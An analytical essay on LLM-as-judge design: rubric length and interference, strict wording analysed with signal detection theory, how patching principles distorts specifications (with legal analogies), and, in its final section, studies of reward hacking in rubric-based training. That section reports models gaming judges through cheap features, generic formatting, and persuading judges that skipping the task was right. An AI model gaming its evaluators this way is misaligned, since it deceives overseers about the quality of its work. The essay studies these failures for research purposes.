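| PERSUADE | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.156 | 0.258 |
| HarmBench | 0.119 | 0.454 | 0.257 | 0.205 |
| BioTAQ | 0.168 | 0.182 | 0.146 | 0.215 |
| TwistDNA | 0.058 | 0.117 | 0.092 | 0.190 |

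The plain rubric did best on three of the four benchmarks, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. They report that it cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that figure compares the five models with weaker ones that used the same plain rubrics, Prometheus on HarmBench and GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA. The reduction therefore came from using stronger judges.

GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric also came about 3 points closer to the experts' essay scores than three administrative assistants did with the same rubric. On BioTAQ, it did about as well as three research assistants with little training in biology. These groups are very small, but the results suggest that even people need more than the rubric to grade as experts do.

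Rewriting the essay rubric raised GPT-4o mini's error by 0.023 but changed the other judges' errors by at most 0.006. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of length, because both rubrics have roughly 650 words without formatting tags. The original describes a typical essay at each score in full sentences, while the rewritten version covers five grading dimensions in short phrases, casts the judge as "Dr. Elena Vargas", and adds two short examples.

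The rewritten version also has a mistake. It gives an overall score of 3 only if at least one dimension is at level 2, so an essay at level 3 on all five dimensions fits none of the six scores. The judges' errors hardly changed, so they presumably gave such essays a sensible score anyway.

On HarmBench, the rewritten rubric nearly quadrupled the average error, but extra text probably wasn't the main cause. The five judges' errors ranged from 0.098 to 0.146 with the plain rubric, but four of the five had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 with the rewritten one. Different judges are unlikely to match so closely unless they gave nearly every answer the same score, and a faulty instruction could make them do that in a prompt of any length. Dev and colleagues don't print the rewritten rubric, so readers can't check whether it contains such an instruction.

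The DSPy prompt that Dev and colleagues print for the essays wrongly asks for a score from 1 to 4, although the experts used 1 to 6. It is also far shorter than the original rubric, with about 90 words of instructions followed by sample essays, so a simpler text isn't always better. They suspect that the search fitted the prompts to the practice answers. The subcriteria may have the same problem. In the printed version, structure and coherence make up 49 percent of an essay's score and language only 8 percent. The original rubric doesn't imply these weights. An algorithm chose them because they worked best on 85 practice essays.

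These results are good evidence that elaborate rewriting is risky and seldom helps, but weak evidence about the effect of length itself. Earlier research may not settle that question either. Dev and colleagues cite a study by Murugadoss and colleagues twice, once as evidence that more detailed rubrics modestly improve grading and once for finding no correlation between detail and accuracy. If both descriptions are fair, the gain from added detail must be small.

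Long lists may cause more trouble for cheaper judges. On BioTAQ, checking items one at a time reduced the error of the three cheaper judges, most of all Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which fell from 0.263 to 0.155, but slightly increased the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with several criteria in one prompt. However, with 48 answers, only Haiku's improvement looks larger than chance would explain, and on TwistDNA the same method made all five judges worse.

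### When criteria affect one another

Adding a criterion can change a judge's verdicts on the existing criteria, even if their wording stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) names this effect rubric interference. The researchers tested four judges: Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, and Llama 3.1 8B. Each judge assessed an answer against one criterion at a time and then against a whole list in a single prompt. Without interference, the verdicts would be the same both times.

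On HealthBench, with up to ten criteria per answer, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7 percent of the criteria, but only 36 percent of the answers kept the same verdict on every criterion. Random variation explains little of this, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98 percent of the time when they repeated an evaluation under the same conditions.

Longer lists of criteria made the problem worse. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points when it judged two criteria together and by 0.36 when it judged eight. Shuffling the list also changed verdicts, and Qwen3-14B kept all of them for only 26 percent of the answers. When the researchers added criteria from unrelated conversations, Qwen3-32B kept all its verdicts on the original criteria for only 20 percent.

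Presenting criteria together rather than separately can move a judge's scores in either direction. In one example, Qwen3-14B graded an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. Given the criteria separately, it scored the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality. Given them together, it scored comprehension 4 and factuality 2. Its explanation also changed, from accepting the concept as accurate but uncited to finding no factual evidence at all. A developer who adds a line about disclaimers may therefore change verdicts about accuracy, and will notice only by rerunning the old cases.

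Self-anchored rubric alignment (SARA) is a training method meant to reduce interference between criteria. The judge first writes an assessment of the whole list of criteria. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each part of that assessment with only the relevant criterion in its prompt. Training moves the judge's probabilities for each token towards the copy's, so that the judge learns to analyse each criterion as if the others were absent. The method needs no human labels.

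With SARA, the share of ResearchQA answers for which Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts all matched its separate ones rose from 22 to 59 percent. Gains on HealthBench were smaller, and Qwen3-32B didn't improve there. After training on ResearchQA alone, Qwen3-14B also became more consistent on the other two datasets, though only slightly on HealthBench.

SARA makes verdicts consistent, but not necessarily correct. If a judge passes the tenfold dose when given one criterion, training with SARA leads it to pass the same dose when given ten. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the reference, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts matched GPT-4.1's 77.3 percent of the time before the training and 73.1 percent afterwards. The other three judges matched it slightly more often after the training.

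Separate verdicts may not be the better target, either. Before the training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it saw the whole list than one criterion at a time (77.3 against 72.9 percent). *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* acknowledges that related criteria may have given it useful context. But GPT-4.1 can be wrong too, and Pan and colleagues, using better labels for comparison, found separate checks much more accurate.

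### Longer prompts and weaker judges

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, varied the length of the prompt more directly. Models were given reference answers and asked to decide whether answers to trivia questions were correct. Three annotators matched the majority verdict 98.5 percent of the time on average, so the task was easy for people. The four prompts were 45, 58, 245 and 301 tokens long. The two shortest only asked for a verdict, the third added guidelines, and the longest also included examples.

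The three strongest judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, agreed slightly more with people as the prompts grew, while the weaker judges agreed less. Thakur and colleagues had adapted the judges' prompts from the human annotators' guidelines, so the text was probably clear enough. They suggest that the weaker judges couldn't follow many instructions at once. But the longer prompts had more words as well as more instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. All these judges are far behind the models of 2026.

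This result is compatible with the large gains small judges made with question-specific rubrics, because those rubrics supplied facts about the right answer. The judges in Thakur and colleagues' study already had the right answer in every prompt, and the guidelines only gave them more to keep track of.

A long list would cause more mistakes even if its items didn't interfere with each other. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o followed individual writing instructions when given each one alone. GPT-4o included required keywords 98 percent of the time, avoided forbidden ones 95 percent, used bullet points correctly 88 percent, and produced the right number of paragraphs 87 percent and of sentences 73 percent. If these failures were independent, it would satisfy all five instructions together only 52 percent of the time. A judge that only has to check such features may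 do better or worse than a model that has to write them, but the same arithmetic applies. A judge that checks ten criteria and is right about each 95 percent of the time, independently, gets all ten right for only 60 percent of answers.

### What does urging strictness change?

Developers often want stricter judges because weak judges tend to let bad answers through. Thakur and colleagues estimated this tendency with a simple model in which a judge reaches the correct verdict with probability P and otherwise guesses, calling the answer correct with probability L. For GPT-4 Turbo, P was 0.87 and L was 0.69. For Llama 2 70B, P was 0.66 and L was 0.99, so it would pass about 34 percent of wrong answers (0.34 × 0.99).

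Suppose a stern instruction changes only how Llama 2 guesses, halving its leniency, L, to 0.5. The judge would then pass 17 percent of wrong answers, but it would also fail 17 percent of right answers, up from less than 1 percent.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, extends this idea to judges whose doubts come in degrees. Suppose a judge forms an impression of how bad each answer is and flags the answer if the impression exceeds a threshold t. The impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They average 0 for good answers and d for bad ones. The separation, d, measures how well the judge can tell bad answers from good ones, and a lower t makes it stricter. Then

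share of bad answers flagged = Φ(d − t)

share of good answers flagged = Φ(−t)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

As an invented illustration, take 1,000 answers to medical questions, of which 100 are bad:

| Judge | Separation d | Threshold t | Bad answers caught, of 100 | Good answers wrongly flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 1 | 0.5 | 69 | 278 |
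| Same judge, told to be strict | 1 | 0 | 84 | 450 |
| More capable judge | 2 | 1 | 84 | 143 |

Urging the original judge to be strict catches 15 more bad answers but wrongly flags 172 more good ones. This is worthwhile only if missing a bad answer does more than about 11 times as much harm as flagging a good one. That may well be true for dangerous doses, but the more capable judge catches as many bad answers and wrongly flags less than a third as many good ones.

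Developers can easily overlook the 172 extra false alarms if they test the new wording only on bad answers such as the tenfold dose. That test shows only the rise from 69 to 84, so the wording seems to have improved the judge's medical knowledge.

Strictness should matter even less when the judge has to choose the better of two answers, as in the 2022 version of Constitutional AI. In the same model, a judge that compares a good answer with a bad one chooses correctly with probability Φ(d/√2), which is 76 percent when d is 1 and 92 percent when d is 2. The threshold doesn't appear in the formula because a stricter judge rates both answers lower by the same amount. Telling the judge to be strict would help only if it also changed which faults the judge looked for.

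Emphasis might increase a judge's separation in some cases. For example, a judge that knows the safe dose but was paying more attention to tone could start checking doses if the principle stressed them. Lee and colleagues' more direct instruction made GPT-4o follow the swapped answer keys more often, but it also specified which source to trust, so we can't attribute the whole increase to its capitals.

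### Evidence on strict and emphatic wording

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) compared how judges responded to three versions of an instruction. Five open models, including OLMo 3 7B and Llama 4 Scout, each judged 619 pairs of answers. The standard instruction was to choose "the better/correct option". The strict one was to apply the criterion strictly, with the added rule that a response with "any material factual or instruction-following error should lose". The third was to check factual support and compliance before choosing.

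The strict instruction adds a rule as well as a sterner tone. A careful reader following the standard wording could prefer a very useful answer with one material error to a dull answer with none, but the strict wording requires the useful answer to lose. If both answers contain such an error, both should lose, yet the judge must still pick one. So any change in the verdicts could come from the rule rather than the tone.

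In one example, the user wants an eight-character password, and one of the two candidates has ten characters. The strict wording makes clear that the wrong length disqualifies a candidate.

Ba and colleagues don't report accuracy under each instruction, so their results can't show whether strictness helped. Their judges also choose between A and B, so strict wording has no threshold to move. Instead, they treat a verdict that changes with the instructions or the order of the answers as a warning sign, and combine it with two other signs into a risk score. On LLMBar, which tests how well judges assess instruction-following, the majority of the five judges was wrong on 37.1 percent of all pairs and on 23.8 percent of the half with the lowest risk scores. The score is useful, but it's unclear how much the strict wording contributed to it.

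There is even less direct evidence about emphasis, because none of these experiments compared prompts that differed only in their capitals, repetition or words like "critical". Both of the plain rubrics that Dev and colleagues print contain capitals. In the essay rubric, weak essays have "ONE OR MORE" of several faults, and in the HarmBench rubric, some responses "MUST contain code artifacts". Judges did well with both rubrics, but Dev and colleagues never tried them in lower case. Thakur and colleagues concluded that better judges are harder to steer with prompts. If this also holds for emphasis, capitals would affect the best judges least, and their effect on weak judges would be hard to predict.

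Developers can run the missing comparison themselves. They need a set of answers that they already know to be good or bad, and two versions of the principle, one with the emphasis and one without. From the share of bad answers flagged, h, and the share of good answers flagged, f, they can estimate the separation:

d = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

In the invented illustration, the original judge has h = 0.69 and f = 0.31, a separation of 1. After the instruction to be strict, h is 0.84 and f is 0.50, so the separation is still 1. If "CRITICAL" raises h and f together in this way, the judge fails more answers of both kinds but is no better at recognising an unsafe dose.

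## How do such rewrites distort the specification?

If adding "CRITICAL" doesn't keep the judge from passing the tenfold dose, developers will probably try other wording, and they may well leave the earlier attempt in the text.

In the following invented example, the developers start again from "prefer the answer that is accurate about medical risk" and add to it four times. Throughout, they want the answer that describes a medicine's risks correctly, without playing them down or exaggerating them.

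### Four additions to one principle

The developers first change the principle to say "be VERY careful about doses". Suppose a healthy adult asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache. One answer gives the usual dose, 1 gram up to four times a day. The other recommends half a gram once a day, to be safe. A competent reader applying the original principle picks the usual dose, because the other answer exaggerates the risk. The new wording gives that reader some reason to pick the half gram, because it is the more careful answer.

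The reader would also conclude that doses matter more than other medical risks, such as bad drug interactions, since only the line about doses has capitals. The developers didn't mean this either. They wrote that line because they had seen a bad verdict about a dose, and they would have written the same line about interactions if the judge had missed one.

The judge still doesn't know the safe dose, so the developers add "prefer answers that advise seeing a doctor". Competent readers now have to work out how this line relates to accuracy. Some will use it only to choose between two accurate answers. Others will let it decide the case even in favour of the tenfold dose, since the line has no limits. Both groups will think that the developers want people with ordinary headaches to see a doctor. Because the developers didn't explain that the referral is only a proxy criterion, it has partly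 replaced their aim.

Next, the developers add "check the dose of paracetamol, ibuprofen, aspirin, codeine and warfarin", naming the five drugs in their failed examples. The list omits drugs such as methotrexate, which people with rheumatoid arthritis usually take once a week and which can kill them if they take it every day. A competent reader would have checked methotrexate under the original principle, but the list gives that reader a reason not to.

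Lawyers know this problem from the maxim that naming some things excludes the rest. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, asks how strongly we should presume that lawmakers excluded whatever they didn't include. He also observes that narrowing a rule seems to take less authority than extending it. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog despite a "No dogs allowed" rule seems a smaller step than using the rule to keep out bears. If readers of a specification feel the same way, they will more readily excuse an answer from a needless check than add methotrexate to the list.

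If the developers put a dose next to each drug, the list also covers too much. Warfarin has no single right dose, because doctors adjust it to each patient's blood tests. A reader who applied a fixed figure would reject correct answers.

Then a nurse asks how much morphine to give a patient after surgery, and the judge prefers an answer that tells her to see a doctor. The line the developers added earlier about referrals supports this verdict, so the fault is in the text. They add "unless the user is a nurse" to fix a problem that their earlier edit caused.

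A competent reader can't tell whether the exception waives only the referral or also the need to be careful about doses. Midwives, paramedics and pharmacists apparently don't qualify, but a nurse who asks about her own chest pain does, even though she should certainly see a doctor. The developers probably meant that the assistant shouldn't send people to a doctor when they are asking as part of a patient's care, but the original principle never told it to send them.

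### How patches build up

Developers who patch one principle will probably patch others. If one of 16 principles is in capitals, a reader can infer that it has priority. If eight are in capitals, the reader learns only that the top priority may be among them, and if all 16 are, the capitals no longer mark a priority.

Exceptions can conflict. Suppose the developers later add that answers about overdoses must always advise seeing a doctor. A nurse then asks about a patient who received too much morphine. The overdose rule requires a referral, the nurse exception waives it, and nothing in the text ranks one above the other. Ten exceptions make 45 pairs that could conflict, and 20 make 190. Most pairs will never apply to the same question, but somebody has to check, and a developer fixing one bad verdict is unlikely to check them all.

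The text also becomes a record of one judge's mistakes. An auditor might ask why it names codeine but not methotrexate. The judge failed on codeine in testing and nobody tested it on methotrexate, so the choice has no medical basis. A newer judge may handle codeine correctly but fail on insulin. The list would then be useless to that judge and still mislead people.

Courts also make rules while deciding single cases. Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* starts from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that the common law decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards. As Caputo points out, judges give reasons for their decisions, and later judges can use those reasons and the facts of the case to work out how far the rule extends. But a patch usually appears in the specification without its case or its reasons. If readers knew that the nurse exception came from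 a question about morphine on a hospital ward, they would have little trouble with the case of the nurse who has chest pain.

### A better score from a worse text

A patch can damage the text and still improve the judge's results. Here are some invented numbers for 100 comparisons between answers to medical questions:

| Text | Weak judge, right verdicts | Competent reader, right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
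| Original principle | 80 | 95 |
| With the line about doctors | 88 | 85 |

The original text leads a competent reader to the wrong answer in 5 cases. Adding the line about doctors raises this to 15, because in 10 more cases the worse answer refers the user to a doctor and the better one doesn't. The same line gives the weak judge 8 more correct verdicts.

After the patch, the weak judge reaches the right answer in 88 cases, but someone who applied the text correctly would reach it in only 85. So in at least three cases, the judge was right only because it didn't follow the text. For example, it may have ignored a referral because the other answer sounded more confident, and that answer happened to be accurate.

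Now the developers replace the weak judge with a competent one that applies the text as written. It gets 85 cases right with the rewritten principle, but would have got 95 right with the original. The developers see only that accuracy has fallen from 88 to 85, so they may well decide the new judge is worse and return to the old one.

The patch's value depends on how long the weak judge stays in use. Per 100 verdicts, the patch prevents a net eight wrong verdicts with the weak judge and causes a net ten with the competent one. If all wrong verdicts do equal harm, the patch reduces total harm only while the competent judge gives less than about 44 percent of all verdicts under the patched text (8 ÷ 18). Developers could delete the line when they change judges, but only if they know which line it is and why it is there.

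Empirical evidence about moving a text from one judge to another is limited, but it looks less discouraging. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual procedure by starting with people's choices between pairs of answers and having a model write principles to explain them. Their program kept principles that helped a model reproduce the choices, so it selected the text partly for its effect on an AI judge. They drew principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others.

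When the principles matched ordinary preferences, judges did about as well without them as with them, so this test can't show whether the judges were using the principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore also swapped the preferred and rejected answers in every pair, so a judge had to follow principles contrary to its habits. GPT-4o agreed with the swapped choices about 66 percent of the time with the principles and 27 percent without them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

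Findeis and colleagues then gave the best set of principles for the swapped choices to several Claude models. The Claude models did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, though some performance was lost in the transfer. They take this as a sign that the principles weren't overfitted to the model that wrote them.

This suggests that a text chosen for its effect on one judge can still work for other capable judges. The experiment doesn't test the invented case above, because its principles summarised existing choices rather than patching a principle that people already understood. Findeis and colleagues also didn't have people apply the principles, so the experiment can't show whether R moved away from H. They note that many different constitutions could explain the same choices. Two texts could therefore produce nearly the same verdicts in testing but lead readers to different answers elsewhere.

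### When precise rules are justified

Legal theorists have a good defence of crude but precise wording, which starts from the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive safely is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards. He treats the amount of detail as a separate question.

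On this view, "accurate about medical risk" is a standard because the judge has to work out what it means for each answer, whereas a list of maximum doses is a rule. "Be VERY careful about doses" is more emphatic, but it is still a standard.

For Schauer, a rule is a generalisation that people follow even where it serves its purpose badly. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible. It excludes some 15-year-olds who would drive responsibly and admits some 17-year-olds who won't, and an official who enforces it accepts both kinds of mistake. Officials who assessed each driver's maturity instead would also make mistakes. Schauer doesn't think it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten, even if the six include some that any sensible person could have avoided by ignoring the rule.

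This defence applies to the weak judge in the invented example, which makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases with the standard and 12 with the line about doctors. Developers who must use that judge and care only about its verdicts should keep the line, even if the judge is confident in its own view of the medicine. Schauer argues that the designer of a procedure can have good reason to restrict decision-makers, even when each of them would reasonably want to follow their own judgment.

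By the same reasoning, developers should drop the line once they have a competent judge, which would make 15 mistakes with it and 5 without it. Schauer insists that the case for rules depends on who will apply them, and in which country and era. A justification that holds for only one judge is not enough for a specification that stays in use through several.

A strong judge might avoid some of the 15 mistakes by considering what the line about doctors was for. But if a decision-maker may set a rule aside whenever its purpose supports a different decision, then in Schauer's account it isn't a rule for that decision-maker. He also describes an intermediate position, which he thinks fits American law, where rules hold unless the reasons against them are strong enough. Developers would want the weak judge to follow the line strictly and the strong judge to set it aside when its purpose supports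 a different decision. But both judges read the same sentence, and the specification has no instructions on which approach to take.

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, shows why better drafting may not remove the trade-off. He compares three ways of deciding when airline pilots must stop flying:

- Nobody may fly after their sixtieth birthday. Everyone understands this rule, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some unsafe ones continue.
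- Nobody may fly who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". This seems close to the aim, but people will interpret it in very different ways.
- Nobody may fly whose combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on appears in a set of tables. This may sort pilots accurately, but it takes a lot of work to apply.

Diver calls the relevant qualities transparency (the words have a clear, shared meaning), congruence (the rule produces the results its makers want) and accessibility (people can apply it without too much effort). He then tries to fix the first two versions. An exception to the age limit for "reasonably healthy" pilots would be vague, and one for pilots who can run five miles in 40 minutes would test the wrong thing. Adding a list of factors to "unreasonable risk" helps little unless the list also specifies how much each factor counts. The nurse exception and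 the list of drugs have similar weaknesses.

Diver concludes that more transparent wording may replace errors in applying a rule (misapplication) with errors in the rule itself (misspecification). He doesn't think this is always a bad exchange. Vague rules are easy to misread, and precise ones make sense when officials handle very many cases or can't be supervised closely. Of the four agencies he studied, the one responsible for mine safety had the most cases and the most transparent standard for penalties.

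AI feedback fits that description quite well, because a judge can make tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than anyone is likely to check by hand. But Diver expects flexible or intricate rules where a wrong classification does great harm, and he gives the death penalty as an example. A wrong verdict about a lethal dose also seems harmful enough to make a crude rule unattractive.

Precise rules for AI judges have further drawbacks that the legal argument doesn't fully capture. A rule helps only if the judge can apply it, and a word limit doesn't help a judge that can't count. Rules for answers are also easier to exploit than an age limit for pilots, because a trained model can add a sentence about doctors to any answer, while a pilot can't change his date of birth. Readers who want to know what the developers value will also take the rule as a statement of those values.

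Developers can measure part of this distortion with an experiment that Diver suggests for laws, in which a random sample of the people who will have to apply a rule decide hypothetical cases. How often they agree with the rulemaker measures congruence, how often they agree with one another measures transparency, and how long they take measures accessibility. The rewriting pipeline built by He and colleagues rewarded transparency but not congruence.

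### Rules for people with ten seconds

Facebook's content moderators are a human example of people who are given detailed rules and have little chance to use their own judgment. In December 2018, The New York Times reported on more than 1,400 pages of these rules, leaked by an employee. According to the New Straits Times version of the report (2019), several dozen employees met every other Tuesday to write rules for more than 7,500 moderators, who received them as a maze of PowerPoint slides. The moderators, many of them working for outside companies, had about ten seconds per post, according to WCCB Charlotte's *FB Has Secret Rule Book For Political Speech*.

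Nobody can weigh the political context of a post in ten seconds, so it makes sense to give moderators something simpler. A news summary on MacSurfer, *Facebook's leaked rulebooks highlight struggle with content moderation*, quotes the Times as saying the documents "distill highly complex issues into simple yes-or-no rules". Facebook seems not to have expected thousands of hurried moderators to apply a standard well, which is the legal argument for using rules instead.

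One Facebook slide told moderators that any post degrading an entire religion violated Indian law and that they should flag it for removal. The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun said that Indian law prohibits blasphemy only under certain conditions, such as when the speaker intends to inflame violence, according to an excerpt in the Berkman Klein Center's *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* (2018). A moderator can quickly see that a post insults a religion, but can hardly establish what its writer intended. Facebook's staff may have dropped the condition for that reason, or they may have misunderstood the law. Either way, a moderator who followed the slide perfectly would have flagged lawful posts.

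Facebook's rules could be confusing as well as crude. The New York Times' *5 Takeaways From Facebook’s Leaked Moderation Documents* says that Facebook aimed for clarity, but that moderators, working in over 100 languages, struggled to find it. Each yes-or-no rule may be clear even if the whole set, with its exceptions for nurses and overdoses, is not.

Facebook (2018) rejected much of this account in a published reply. It denied that its policies were secret or ad hoc, and said it updated them in response to trends its reviewers noticed and to feedback from inside and outside the company. The press reports don't compare moderators' error rates under these rules with their error rates under shorter, more general ones. Moderators with ten seconds per post might well have made more mistakes under general standards.

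Facebook did keep its instructions for moderators separate from its general policy. Its Community Standards set out what users may post, and its internal guidelines, which by then were also public, explain how to enforce those standards. Diver also distinguishes external rules for the public from internal rules for officials. He expects internal rules to be less precise because agencies can train and supervise their staff, but he makes an exception for inspectors who work far from their superiors and need detailed written guidance. Facebook's outsourced moderators resemble those inspectors. If a slide misstates Indian law, Facebook can correct the slide without changing its Community Standards. But when developers write the line about doctors into the principle, the mistake appears in the text that both the public and the weak judge read.

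## What does a model learn when it is trained on the rewritten principles?

Wording that developers add to help a weak judge can affect the trained model through the judge's rewards or through the text itself. For example, they might add "prefer the answer that advises the user to see a doctor". A model trained only on the rewards learns that giving this advice raises its score, and it will tend to add the advice in whatever way is easiest. If the model also trains on the text, it learns that its developers want it to give this advice.

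### When the model sees only rewards

In rubric-based training, the model usually writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is that the answer recommends seeing a doctor. Adding a sentence with that recommendation raises the score of any answer that lacked one by 0.1. Getting the dose right may raise the score just as much, but it requires medical knowledge. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

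Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added such preferences to the reward. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for itself, or a fixed format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each feature separately, once with instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and once with health questions from HealthBench. The bonus works much like a proxy criterion that a judge applies faithfully.

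The model came to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. To find out why some features took longer than others, Wang, Hao and colleagues looked at the first 60 training steps and calculated

odds ratio = odds that a good answer has the feature / odds that a bad answer has it

A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in good answers.

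| Rewarded feature | Training questions | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

In both collections, a higher ratio went with an earlier start. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training at first reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it. If so, proxy criteria should be especially easy to exploit, because developers choose them for their association with good answers. But this evidence comes from only six runs, and none of the features was much more common in good answers, whereas a referral might be.

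Even a bonus for a harmless feature, blessing the user, removed most of the model's gain on HealthBench. The model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only 43.2 after training with the bonus for blessings. With a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a more general test, the model trained to bless users did as well as the one trained without a bonus, so developers who checked only that test would have missed the problem. The bonus was large, since Wang, Hao and colleagues counted a rubric score of just over 0.5 as success. A single line in a long specification would probably have a weaker effect.

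### Why a judge's test score can mislead

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers it has to grade. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. On answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 82.9 percent of the medical criteria and 75.8 percent of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92 percent of each.

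Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the judge now passed but hadn't passed at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new passes that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new passes

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medicine and between 19 and 28 percent on science, with no upward trend.

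The exploitation rate isn't directly comparable with the test results, because new passes probably include many borderline cases. But an agreement rate of 82.9 percent wouldn't lead developers to expect the rise. The two judges also made much the same kinds of mistake, such as passing a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes.

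HealthBench was a partly independent check. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3 percent after 200 steps and fell to 27.7 percent by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 31.6 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers as a check. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72 percent, while Claude's peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

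Even if Claude is a harsher grader, a constant difference in harshness can't make one score fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues blame generic criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in many rubrics and can be satisfied with the same layout every time. This explanation is worrying for anyone patching a specification, because most of a specification's lines apply to a very wide range of questions.

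One remedy is to remove a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Removing about half raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science and from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medicine. But duplicate criteria weaken this protection. If r criteria require the same thing and each has a probability f of removal, the requirement disappears with probability fʳ. With three copies and f = 0.5, that happens only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria together worked better.

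In a rubric with equal weights, including a request for disclaimers three times triples the reward for them, so a developer who repeats the request because the judge keeps missing it may also be increasing that reward. The effect of repetition is less clear in a principle that a judge reads as a whole, since no formula sets how much each sentence counts.

### Does adding text for a weak judge help in training?

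Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this fairly directly. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of correctness and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring and some didn't. This training made the difference between the two kinds much smaller on a fixed test set, but they still behaved very differently when used to train other models. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges earned ever higher rewards from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall.

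The researchers then gave those weak judges rubrics written by a more capable model, gpt-oss-120b, but the trained models still did poorly by gpt-oss-120b's standard. Gunjal and colleagues did get better models by giving weak judges question-specific rubrics, so added text can help in training. The two studies differ in their tasks and in how they measured success, and it's hard to say which difference matters.

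Models trained with the judges that reasoned scored very highly with gpt-oss-120b. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to persuade the judge that not doing the task was right. One of them, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

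Liu and colleagues had tried to prevent this by adding a rule to the judges' prompt against answers designed to win high scores, which had appeared in preliminary runs. The rule may have stopped some tricks, but the models found one it didn't stop. This result also casts some doubt on every study that uses a stronger model to measure quality, including the two by Mahmoud and Yang and their colleagues. A trained model may be fooling the stronger judge too, in which case the true quality is even lower than it looks.

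### When the criteria themselves are at fault

A judge that applied every criterion correctly could still train a bad model if the criteria were flawed. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical rubrics they had deliberately altered. The model scored 43.7 on a set of HealthBench questions when trained with ambiguous criteria, but only 4.3 when trained with negated ones. Its results on MedQA, a medical exam, hardly differed (62.1 and 61.2 percent), so the model trained with negated criteria had apparently kept its medical knowledge and learned to write bad answers. A patch changes the text far less than negation does, and its effects would be harder to notice.

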